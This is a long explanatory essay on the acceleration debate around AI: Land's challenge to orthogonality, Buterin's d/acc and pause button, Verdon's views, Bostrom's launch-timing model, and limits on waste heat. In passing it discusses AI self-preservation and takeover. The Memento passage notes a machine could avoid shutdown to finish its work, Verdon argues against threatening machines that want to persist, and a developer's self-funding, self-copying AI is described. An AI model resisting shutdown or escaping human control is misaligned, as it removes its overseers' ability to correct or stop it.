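The plan to race first and support good lives later assumes that a machine can keep a final goal for billions of years while it does other things. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, such a machine is possible. Taylor quotes the definition from *Superintelligence*, which is that more or less any final goal could in principle be combined with more or less any level of intelligence. An AI could therefore be far cleverer than we are and still have making paper clips as its only final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* adds that the thesis is meant to be true in practice, not just by definition. It would be undermined if, for instance, a machine had special difficulty preserving any goal except kindness.

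Nick Land, from whom e/acc took half its name, rejects the thesis. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the AI safety organization Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reconstructs his argument in *Book review*, an essay on his collected blog posts.

Land starts from the drives behind instrumental convergence, such as self-preservation and the acquisition of resources, which Steve Omohundro described in 2008. Most people in AI safety regard these drives as means to other goals. Land thinks they are the only real purposes, because nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating one that was useful for something else. Our love of sweetness, for example, began as a way to find calories. He concludes that values don't come from above intelligence to direct it. *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog essay on the dispute, challenges anyone who puts a higher end above the pursuit of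 resources to say what it is and why it should be at the top.

The sweetness example can also be used against him. People now drink diet cola for its sweetness, though it has almost no calories, and many use contraception. A means that becomes an end can stop serving its original purpose, roughly as an orthogonalist would predict.

Land's more interesting argument is about reflection. Orthogonalists imagine offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because the result would be terrible by his present values, and they infer that intelligent agents protect their goals. Land instead imagines a pill that would greatly increase your intelligence but might change your values unpredictably. He asks whether there is "anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing. He argues that if you refuse this pill, you are defending values you have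 chosen not to examine, and you will probably lose to someone who took it.

Taylor is inclined to take the pill. She thinks most human values are too vague to apply to the universe until someone has thought them through, and asks, as an example, how a rabbit would want us to arrange the stars into computers. But she doesn't think Land has shown that a paperclip maximizer is impossible. Such a machine would already have thought so much that a little more thinking would hardly change what it did. Taylor doesn't mention it, but the machine could also answer Land's question easily, because it trusts the number of paperclips.

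Her own, more technical objection to Bostrom is that goals and intelligence are not fully independent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink and less money. Avoiding all such traps takes a lot of computation, so more intelligent agents will tend to have more consistent preferences. But an AI's preferences can be consistent whatever its goal is, even if that goal is to make paper clips or cause misery.

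*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a later paper in Land's spirit, argues from competition instead. In a ruthless race, a paperclip maximizer has to keep translating between its goal and what is useful, and it may lose to systems that pursue power directly. This turns a philosophical dispute into a question of how much the translation slows the machine. If the slowdown is one part in a billion, the goal will survive the race to the last reachable galaxy, but if it is 1 per cent on every decision, the goal probably won't. Nobody has measured the slowdown for any system that could compete on such a scale, and it may differ between goals.

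Even if Land is right that the winners want only more intelligence, they might not feel anything. His argument doesn't address experience, so it is as compatible with the second and third columns of the table as with the first. Land doesn't mind this possibility. In an Aeon essay of June 2026, quoted by Science and Culture, the philosopher Vincent Lê says that Land finds joy in the thought that nothing human will make it out of the near future.

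### Different things to fear

Someone who accepts orthogonality and doubts that intelligence brings consciousness has two worries. An AI with the wrong goal may take over, or obedient AI may be so useful that conscious beings gradually disappear from the economy. Solving the first problem would not solve the second, because a company could use a perfectly obedient system to outcompete every business that still employs conscious workers.

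A follower of Land expects reflection or competition to erode any goal we give a machine, and so sees little reason to fear one built to make paper clips, or to spend much effort on giving it better goals. Work on AI values then looks like a delay, and a dangerous one if rivals don't wait. But for an orthogonalist, if the machine that wins this race can keep its original goal, choosing that goal may be the most important thing people ever do, and they may get only one attempt.

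If the e/acc notes are right that conscious machines always beat unconscious ones, the machines that spread will have experiences and the galaxy will not be empty. But selection will not make those experiences pleasant, and pain itself evolved because it is useful. In the example based on Hanson's model, 255 of every 256 seeds are lost, so if the seeds were conscious and minded failing, the typical life at the frontier would be bad. A welfarist who accepted the notes' claim about zombies would have to worry about the third column instead of the second.

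## Whether to slow AI: the disputes of 2026

If people get only one attempt at choosing what powerful machines will want, they have an obvious reason to take their time. On 25 March 2026, Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin and Guillaume Verdon debated whether to slow AI, on a podcast from the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (a16z crypto, 2026) covers thermodynamics, entropy and civilization for about 20 of its 98 minutes before a chapter called "The core disagreement". The two men reach the question of slowing AI after nearly an hour.

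Buterin doesn't oppose artificial general intelligence, but according to Coinlive, he said in the debate that reaching it in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He also complained of an "extremely imbalanced acceleration" in America, where some people build advanced technology while others in the same city are homeless. The Kardashev scale doesn't measure this imbalance because it counts only total energy use, and someone could make the complaint while accepting everything Verdon believes about energy.

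### Defensive acceleration

Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the *d* can also stand for decentralization, democracy or differential. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin 2023) compares three pictures of the future. Opponents of technology see safety behind us and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see dangers behind us and utopia ahead. Buterin also sees dangers behind us, but he sees several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He thinks people have to choose a path deliberately, because following the formula "maximize profit" won't automatically lead to the right one.

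In practice, d/acc means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and provably secure software. Profit alone may not be enough to get these technologies widely used. For example, a café owner who filters her air protects her customers and everyone they would have infected, but only the customers pay her, so she will probably buy less filtering than the city needs.

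Buterin named two risks from AI in the debate, according to Coinlive. One is proliferation, which puts a very powerful technology into the wrong hands. The other, which keeps him awake at night, is authoritarian control that is permanent and that nobody can escape. The obvious remedy for each risk makes the other worse. Suppose that *n* groups each have a powerful AI, and that each group independently has a chance *m* of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

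1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If *m* is 0.1 per cent, five groups give a risk of about 0.5 per cent a year, and a thousand groups give 63 per cent. A government that noticed this would want to keep *n* small, but five groups with an enormous advantage over everyone else are also in a good position to rule them. Defensive technology lowers *m* instead. If *m* fell to 0.001 per cent, even a thousand groups would give a risk of only 1 per cent, and a free society could live with far more of them. (This assumes that good defences exist. Nobody knows what would defend people against an AI much cleverer than they are.)

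Verdon partly agrees. In the Manifold interview of July 2026, he said that the antidote to harmful uses of AI is a better AI that strengthens our computer systems and our biology. He objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which he regards as purely destructive. He and Buterin disagree about whether good defences will arrive in time if nobody prioritises them. Verdon's optimism is more plausible for software than for disease. A company can sometimes patch a program within hours, but a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, and a virus can spread around the world in that time.

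### From a pause button to fewer data centres

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres, to halt AI research and keep its benefits and risks under democratic control. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025) reports that Buterin preferred to build a "pause button" that could cut computing power by 90 to 99 per cent if the risks became more acute. He had described one design in an essay in January 2025. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed a permit every week, and the same permit would cover all such chips worldwide, so nobody could switch off only a rival's machines. He had in mind a pause of a year or two.

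By November 2026, Buterin had come to support slowing AI without waiting for an emergency. On 3 November, people in ten US states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, 28 of which would limit building if passed. Five days later, Buterin gave three reasons for thinking that slower growth in computing power "seems quite net good", which Frances (2026) sets out in *Crypto Bubble Check*.

His first reason was that the delay would be short. Thanks to better algorithms, he wrote, today's data centres will be able to do in four years, and probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. This assumes something about where progress comes from. Suppose better algorithms add *a* doublings of useful computation a year and new hardware adds *h*. Together they add 2(*a* + *h*) doublings in two years. Algorithms alone take

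2(*a* + *h*)/*a* years

to get as far, which is four years if *a* and *h* are equal. If hardware contributes twice as much as algorithms, it is six. Researchers also need computers to test new algorithms, so a freeze on hardware would probably lower *a* as well. Buterin's figure is reasonable, but the delay could easily be longer.

He also argued that we need the time to protect the world against cyberattacks and biological risks, and that slowing AI by a year would slow science by much less than a year, because many things besides AI hold research back.

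None of this is longtermist. Buterin said he was making the case "without any controversial 'doomer arguments'", and it would appeal to someone who cared only about the next decade. Others also called for a slower pace that year. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Longtermists can support calls like these because of the astronomical number of lives that might follow, but people can also support them simply because they want fewer cyberattacks.

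### A two-year pause on each account

Longtermists who hold the total view seem to have a much simpler argument for slowing AI. By Bostrom's reasoning, a two-year pause is worth it if it lowers existential risk by more than two in a billion.

Such a longtermist can still oppose a pause, because the decision depends almost entirely on whether pausing makes us safer, which is hard to judge. Nobody can estimate existential risk to the nearest billionth, and a real pause would probably change the risk by far more than that, in one direction or the other. Suppose it will either lower the risk by one percentage point or raise it by one. The pause is then worth it if the chance that it helps is above 50.00001 per cent, so the two lost years barely affect the decision.

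Pausing AI development might not make it safer. If the most careful companies stop, careless ones may take the lead. Chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden when it ends. The officials who enforce the pause might also find reasons to keep their new powers.

The threshold is a million times higher if humanity will never be safe for long. With Thorstad's constant risk of 10 per cent per century, a two-year pause has to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points. Someone with a person-affecting view would instead ask how many people will die waiting for better medicine.

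A made-up example shows how to evaluate the same pause under each account. The example has four possible outcomes, and how much a pause changes their probabilities depends on how governments enforce it.

| Outcome | No pause | Lightly enforced pause | Heavily enforced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| People settle the galaxy and live well | 80% | 82% | 79% |
| Machines that feel nothing replace people and settle it | 10% | 7% | 7% |
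| Everyone dies and nothing expands | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| A permanent world government keeps humanity on Earth | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| **Expected score by welfare** | **80** | **82** | **79** |
| **Expected score by energy captured** | **90** | **89** | **86** |

A settled galaxy scores 100 on energy no matter who settles it, but 100 on welfare only if its inhabitants live well. The other outcomes score roughly zero because one planet is tiny compared with a galaxy. The two-year delay changes the scores too little to show.

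The welfarist and someone who wants energy captured agree on every probability, but the welfarist chooses the light pause and the other prefers no pause. The welfarist rejects the heavy pause only because it raises the chance of permanent government by three more percentage points. People with identical values could easily differ by three points on that estimate, and they would then disagree about the heavy pause as fiercely as any longtermist disagrees with Verdon.

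If a pause did nothing to stop machines from replacing people, both accounts would rank it in the same way.

### Verdon's answer to a pause

Near the end of the Manifold interview, the filmmaker John Greer asked Verdon whether he would want China to keep going if the United States paused its most advanced AI. Someone who wanted civilization to capture more energy, and didn't care whose civilization it was, would have to say yes. Verdon answered a slightly different question, saying that even if America and China agreed to pause, they would secretly carry on because there is "too much upside".

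He may be right, though a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Cheating would get easier with time. If Buterin is right about algorithms, a small, inconspicuous site will eventually be able to do what only a huge one can do today.

Hsu argued that stopping dangerous AI means stopping it everywhere, since a country left out of the agreement, such as Singapore, would keep building and win. This would require a world government, and whoever ran it would control everyone else. Verdon added that power attracts people who want it for themselves. He thinks Amodei is probably a good man, but that he underestimates how dishonest others can be and might lose his company and its AI to somebody worse.

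This is a strong objection to an agency that runs the world's best AI while banning everyone else's. It is weaker against Buterin's pause button, because three bodies that can only switch chips off together have much less worth stealing. The danger would be secretly exempted chips, whose owner could keep developing AI during the pause.

Verdon told Greer that he used to favour pure decentralization but now thinks some balance with central control is important. He argues that because so little information reaches the people at the top, they should send few instructions back down, as the Federal Reserve does when it sets an interest rate. He thinks no current proposal for regulating AI works this way, and that for now no regulation is best. But a worldwide limit on computing power is also a single number, so by his standard it should be among the better kinds of regulation.

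### What each side fears most

Verdon most fears a world government that would take over the leading laboratories and persuade the public that ordinary people can't be trusted with AI. The government would then use its own AI to predict how people think and manufacture their consent to anything. He told Hsu that he "would rather die than let that outcome happen."

Thermodynamics doesn't explain the strength of that feeling. In the same interview, Verdon defends persistence as a standard, and a tyranny that lasted a million years would meet it rather well. He argues that the tyranny wouldn't last, because the backward world couldn't stop an asteroid and the accelerated one could. But he also argues as a welfarist would, saying that tyranny is "no way to live" and that he expects the accelerated world to offer long lives of very high quality.

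The risk of an asteroid strike is a reason not to stop AI development forever. But asteroids as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one hitting during a two-year pause is about one in 50 million. Even if only advanced AI could have saved us, that chance is trivial compared with any likely effect of the pause on the risks from AI.

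Longtermists fear permanent stagnation too. Bostrom's standard list of existential catastrophes includes a humanity that survives but never develops its technology much further, and an unshakeable dictatorship would also waste most of the future's potential value. So longtermists want to prevent the same outcome that Verdon would rather die than see and that deeply worries Buterin. They disagree about how it would come about and how likely other disasters are. Verdon thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is close to zero, and Buterin has put it at about 10 per cent. If catastrophe is that unlikely, a pause offers too little safety to justify the dangers of enforcing it.

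These forecasts largely determine what each side thinks about open models, which anyone can download and run. Verdon wants as many people as possible to have powerful AI, because he thinks a large gap in capabilities is the greatest danger. He would extend America's free speech guarantee to machine-made speech and add a "Second Amendment" for computing power, so that people can own the AI they rely on. He wants a smaller gap, but doesn't insist that everyone own a supercomputer. Longtermists who worry most about dictators may side with him, but those who worry most about engineered diseases expect open models to raise *n*, and point out that nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

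Verdon wants more companies at the frontier, including rivals to Elon Musk, whom he credits with pitching his own company in e/acc's terms. But competitors keep one another in check only if they stay close in capability, and that depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every year, a company six months behind always has about 70 per cent of the leader's capability. But if AI speeds up its own development, the first doubling might take a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on. The follower would then have 67 per cent of the leader's capability after one year, but only 20 per cent after 22 and a half months. An open model that is always six months behind would offer less and less protection against the leader. If the growth that Verdon hopes for accelerates in this way, slowing the leader would be one of the simplest ways to get the balance of power he wants.

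### Fears that come true

Verdon also objects to the discussion of AI risk itself. He thinks people "hyperstition" the outcomes they dwell on. The word comes from Nick Land's circle and refers to fictions or beliefs that bring about what they describe. On this view, a driver who stares at a lamp post steers towards it. Similarly, someone obsessed with dangerous viruses may start studying how to make them, and one may then escape from the laboratory.

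This argument has some basis in history. People who feared superintelligence described it so vividly that others set out to build it, and Greer said that some of the worriers in Berkeley now regret having helped. But the effect depends on what people do with their fear. Looking for asteroids doesn't attract them, and some people who study viruses make vaccines. The argument also applies to Verdon, who described his own nightmare in detail when Hsu asked about it, after saying he almost didn't want to in case he gave anyone ideas.

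He also thinks people wrongly imagine machines as greedy, suspicious humans. He said present systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence". They start up, read notes "like in *Memento*", do some work and shut down. The comparison isn't reassuring, because the man in *Memento* can't form new memories but still hunts his wife's killer for months using notes, photographs and tattoos. Other people exploit his condition, and he kills the wrong men. A machine could also use notes to pursue a goal for months. It could have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it didn't value survival for its own sake, because being switched off would stop it from finishing its work.

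Verdon accepts that someone might build machines that do want to persist. He says that people who threatened to unplug such machines or bomb their data centres would be provoking a war, and he concludes that we should stop threatening them. A longtermist could agree about the risk of war and conclude that we should be very slow to build such machines.

### Whether AI should succeed us

In a post that Reason quotes, Verdon wrote as Beff Jezos, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." This sounds as if he would gladly see people replaced. He was gentler in the interview, where he said he wanted a symbiosis in which neither people nor machines are parasites on the other. In his view, AI might improve our genes, lengthen our lives and help us adapt to Mars. Some people would merge with machines, and he would like to upload his own mind. Other machines would have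 no connection to humanity at all. He expects all of this to happen and says he is at peace with it.

Hsu put the objection to Verdon on behalf of someone who is attached to the human body and doesn't care whether something much better comes along. If humans go away, this person says, "nothing can compensate me for that." Verdon said he understood the feeling, because evolution favours creatures that want copies of themselves in the future. But he asked people to look from outside at every tribe and culture competing for territory, as if in a Petri dish, and said they are all made of the same rare and precious kind of matter. Later he compared critics who find e/acc not human-centred enough to people who shouted at Galileo for saying the Earth wasn't the centre of the universe.

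A father who saves his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's child isn't mistaken about her importance to the universe in the way Galileo's opponents were mistaken about the Earth's position. He may well agree that the two children matter equally from an impartial point of view, and still have a reason to save his own. The comparison with Galileo's opponents works better against someone who claims that only humans *can* matter, but the person Hsu described hadn't claimed that.

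Verdon also wants to know how to align "humans and our culture" with the persistence of machines, as well as machines with human wishes. Buterin, by contrast, warned that giving AI more autonomy without strong human alignment could increase the risks. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, he was responding to a developer called Sigil, who claimed to have built an AI that earns enough to run itself, improves itself and makes copies "without a human". If Sigil's program works, it is a small success by the standard of persistence, because it pays for its own upkeep and reproduces. A welfarist would first ask whether it benefits anyone and whether anyone can still turn it off.

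## Welfare arguments for speed and thermodynamic arguments for caution

People who judge AI only by whether it will benefit anyone can still want it as soon as possible. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), Marc Andreessen argued for speed partly because AI could save lives. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, says in The Last Invention's *The Accelerationists* (2025) that AI will probably make human extinction less likely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates that people alive today could often expect longer lives if superintelligence arrived soon. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, start from nearly the same physics as e/acc but conclude that civilization should limit the heat it produces.

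| | For speed | For caution |
|---|---|---|
| **From energy or entropy** | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | Zhu and Zhu |
| **From welfare** | Andreessen, Hoffman, Bostrom in 2026 | Bostrom in 2003, Greaves and MacAskill, Buterin |

If the ground of value decided the attitude to AI risk, nobody would argue for speed from welfare or for caution from thermodynamics.

### Andreessen on growth and lives saved

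Andreessen wrote that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so any slowing of AI would lead to more deaths. He called deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented a form of murder. A welfarist can accept that delay leads to some deaths and still favor it if it prevents more deaths on average. If a new drug would save 1,000 people this year but has a one-in-ten chance of killing 20,000, a regulator who holds it back for tests saves 1,000 lives on average. Andreessen's argument therefore depends on his forecast that AI, as Truthdig quotes him, "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it".

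He also appealed to growth. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen and Grosser 2023), the artist Ben Grosser blacked out most of the manifesto's words and left little except "growth", "markets" and "more". The phrase "everything good is downstream of growth" survives. It treats growth as a means to good things, as Ana did before she turned against growth when households got poorer. Jones (2023) quotes Andreessen's belief that the population can "quite easily expand to 50 billion people or more", and far beyond that once we settle other planets.

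Andreessen wants everyone to use as much energy as Americans do, and then a thousand times more. An American uses about 10 kilowatts, so the target for today's eight billion people is about 8 × 10¹⁶ watts, well past Type I on the Kardashev scale. That target should satisfy Verdon, but Andreessen wants the energy for what people can do with it.

### Hoffman's portfolio of risks

Hoffman, who doesn't like being called an accelerationist, accepts that AI adds a new existential risk but thinks it should be weighed alongside the existing risks from nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and climate change. He expects a superintelligence to lower the total risk because it could help with all four of those threats.

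Whether AI lowers the total risk depends on how its own risk compares with the risks it could remove. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, one in 30 for pandemics and one in a million for asteroids, which total about 3.5 per cent. He puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent, so even an AI that eliminated the other four risks would leave us worse off. Hoffman's estimate must be much lower. He told The Last Invention that the 60 per cent figure he attributes to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton is "completely incorrect".

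His argument also supports having superintelligence more strongly than it supports having it soon. By Ord's figures, waiting ten years exposes us to about 0.35 percentage points of risk from the other four sources. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers AI risk by more than that.

Hoffman doubts that it would. He has never seen people sit in a room and agree on anything so important, even on climate change, where the physics is simpler. If campaigners tell everyone to slow down, he says, only developers who share their concern for humanity will listen, and the others will take the lead. He would rather critics help steer the technology's development.

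### Bostrom's risky operation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since about 170,000 people die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with fatal heart disease, who isn't safe without the operation either.

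He takes a person-affecting view. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 per cent a year, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone. Compared with never launching, it raises life expectancy if

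(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised the 40 years only to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

People can also wait for AI to become safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best date amounts to launching once the remaining risk has fallen to

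(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

At that point, another year's safety work would save less expected life than another year's ordinary deaths would cost. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
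| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the second row, the model recommends launching when there is still about a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

Other assumptions change the dates. With a 20 per cent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years by 3 per cent a year lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, there should be no wait. If each extra year of life matters a little less than the one before, the wait is 1.1 years.

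The basic model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes everyone has the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. Bostrom's count of daily deaths implies a current rate of about 0.75 per cent, because most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. If the model starts from that rate and raises it as today's population ages, keeping the average at 40 years, the best wait in the same case grows from eight months to about eight years.

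In a more elaborate version, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, when researchers can test the real system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk slowly until then and very quickly in the few months after. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best pause before deployment is about nine months. If the world could also choose how fast to reach AGI, it should follow Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" by reaching it immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years.

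The best launch date also differs between people. An old or sick person has more to lose by waiting than a healthy 20-year-old, and someone whose life is miserable has less to lose if the launch goes wrong.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark 2026) as "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Bostrom is more guarded. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire, including a permanent surveillance apparatus, but says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts people who may never exist, for later work that he warns "might never get done".

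Suppose, in the spirit of Bostrom's 2003 argument, that a successful AI launch leads to a billion years of steady value, and that the risk of failure again starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. On the total view, we should wait until the risk is about one in 100 million, which takes about 160 years, assuming nothing else destroys us first. Someone who wanted to capture as much energy as possible would wait just as long if a failed launch left nothing behind to expand. But if the AI that killed us would go on to capture that energy itself, that person would see no reason to wait.

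So two welfarists with identical forecasts can disagree by more than a century, depending on whether they count people who don't exist yet.

### A limit on waste heat

Zhu and Zhu share the e/acc notes' view that nature favours systems that dissipate more energy. They call growth a physical imperative and answer the question of whether to halt it with "an unequivocal no", but they worry about the heat it produces. All the energy a data centre uses becomes heat, and if that energy came from coal, gas or uranium, the Earth has to radiate it away on top of the sunlight it already absorbs. They exempt solar and wind power, which only redirect energy that was arriving anyway.

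Their main equation adds up the heat that civilization gives off:

*Ė*(total) = *Ė*(base) − *Ė*(saved) + *Ė*(AI).

Here *Ė*(base) is the rate before AI, *Ė*(saved) is what AI saves by running the economy more efficiently, and *Ė*(AI) is what the AI itself gives off. Suppose the base is 100 units, AI saves 30 and its computers add 5. The total falls to 75, and people have to decide what to do with the net saving of 25.

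| Path | Use of the saving | Total heat |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | There is none | Grows with the economy until it passes the Earth's limit |
| Environmentalist | Keep a good part of it | Settles below 100 |
| Centrist | Spend all of it on more AI and growth | Returns to about 100 |
| Accelerationist | Spend all of it and use up the remaining room | Rises to just under the limit |

The paper recommends staying close to the centrist path. It calls the accelerationist path fragile because a civilization just below the limit has no room for error. A superintelligence could design safety margins, but it would base them on past experience, and a huge solar storm or a climate feedback that nobody had modelled could push the planet past the limit. The paper also warns against permanently low growth, which might leave us too weak to deal with an asteroid or a pandemic.

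This conclusion doesn't follow from the equation, which is only bookkeeping and would be just as true if AI saved nothing. Zhu and Zhu suggest that AI's own demand might overtake its savings once AI manages more than three times today's human production, and might exceed the limit at ten times, but both figures are only illustrations, and they never estimate the limit. Their accelerationist path is fragile because they define it as running up to the limit. An accelerationist who stopped at half the limit would have a large margin and might still use far more energy than the centrist. The equation also doesn't show that our present heat output is the right target.

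Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, which ends up as about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases we have added trap about 3 watts per square metre. To match that, waste heat would have to grow about 75-fold, to the output of 1.5 million one-gigawatt data centres. Data centres used roughly 50 gigawatts in 2024, so their power use would have to double about 15 times to reach that level. That would take about 30 years at one doubling every two years, or 90 years at one every six.

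Waste heat is therefore a distant but real problem, and welfarists have as much reason to care about it as anyone. If Andreessen's 8 × 10¹⁶ watts came from fusion reactors on Earth, the reactors would add about two-thirds as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun and warm it by nearly 40 °C. To avoid this, he would have to put most of them in space, as Zhu and Zhu suggest for data centres.

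Their argument that AI will save energy begins well. They estimate that finding better routes for 40,000 large ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. A tonne of fuel oil holds about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, so the saving would be thousands of times the energy used. But they also count war, bureaucracy and "human ego" as waste heat that AI could eliminate, without measuring any of it. They then propose handing diplomacy and strategic planning to "highly aligned" AI systems. A longtermist worried about AI would consider this one of the most dangerous things we could do, because nobody knows how to guarantee that the systems are aligned.

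Zhu and Zhu are cautious about heat but quite relaxed about most of what AI might do, although they fear that a self-managing AI economy could expand until it overheated the planet. Ostwald, who told people to squander no energy, is a purer advocate of saving energy. Zhu and Zhu mainly want intelligence on Earth to last. That goal is close to Verdon's more recent standard of persistence, but it leads them to a limit on energy use that he would strongly oppose.

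### Torres and the shared vision

Émile Torres sees the quarrel between effective accelerationists and longtermists as a family dispute, mainly about how dangerous AI is. That would explain why it is so easy to argue for either speed or caution from either welfare or thermodynamics. According to Truthdig, using more energy may be the best way to create more of what longtermists value, so the two camps can want nearly the same future. Both also want a larger population.

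Verdon accuses longtermists of being too attached to humanity in its present form. Torres replies on their behalf that Ord thinks preserving humanity unchanged forever "may also squander our legacy", and that Bostrom objects to our being replaced by machines *without consciousness*.

Torres also places longtermists in a "TESCREAL bundle" (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) and treats e/acc as a variant of it. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* criticizes the grouping and points out that Torres was a longtermist philosopher before deciding the ideology was deeply harmful. That background may explain Torres's tone, but it doesn't rebut the comparison with e/acc. Verdon doesn't seem to have replied to Torres directly. In an earlier interview that Torres quotes, Verdon said that the two movements "align on quite a few things"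 but are ultimately optimizing for different things.

Both of them can be right, because two people can agree on the best future and still rank the bad ones differently. The difference in values that Torres plays down is about how good a galaxy of unconscious machines would be, and it affects the argument about AI only to the extent that people think such a galaxy is likely.

### Values, forecasts and interests

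Values explain some of the disagreement, but the important division may not be between entropy and welfare. Even Verdon told The Last Invention that "the whole point of accelerationism is economic growth and prosperity" and said that AI doctors would save countless lives. If he means it, his case for speed rests at least partly on welfare, as Andreessen's and Hoffman's do. Bostrom's two papers both argue from welfare, yet their recommendations differ much more than those of these three men.

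Forecasts explain more of the disagreement, and they differ on more than the probability of catastrophe. Verdon also expects little from safety research, saying that people will have some "control knobs" for AI but fewer than they want. In Bostrom's basic model, someone who believes that the risk won't fall with time should launch superintelligence immediately, even if the risk is 80 per cent. Hoffman thinks that calls to slow down mostly weaken the people who are careful. A longtermist who accepted either Verdon's claim or Hoffman's would lose the main reason for a pause without changing any values, unless humanity could do without superintelligence altogether.

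Party politics explains little. Hoffman is a large donor to the Democrats, and Andreessen backed Donald Trump in 2024. The Last Invention also features a socialist, Alex Williams, who wants machines to free people from dangerous and pointless work. Andreessen describes techno-optimism as a material philosophy, not a political one. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Distrust of government helps explain why people who fear an AI catastrophe may still oppose a pause, since somebody would have to enforce it. Yet Buterin, who fears permanent authoritarian rule, has come to support slowing AI.

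Commercial interest fits better. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, Hoffman has invested in OpenAI and co-founded a company that uses AI to look for drugs, and Verdon designs AI chips. Verdon, in turn, accuses safety specialists who want every company to have a safety department of "arguing for [their] own paycheck". People on both sides may well believe what benefits them financially. But Verdon wrote the e/acc notes before he founded his company, and Bostrom has no obvious stake in a fast launch. Money probably does more to explain which arguments get heard than why people believe them. A forecast can also be right even if the person making it profits from it, so we still have to check it.

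There seems to be no survey that compares the moral views of the two camps. In surveys of effective altruists, most respondents have called themselves consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, but many effective altruists aren't longtermists, and e/acc appears to have no equivalent survey. A useful survey would ask e/acc supporters whether they would back a pause if they believed that AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and that a pause would halve that chance. It would also ask longtermists whether they would still want a pause if they believed it would achieve nothing. If most people in both groups changed their minds, their different forecasts would explain most of the disagreement. An e/acc supporter who still opposed the pause because the machines would carry on anyway would be one of the few people whose answer depends on the thermodynamic account.
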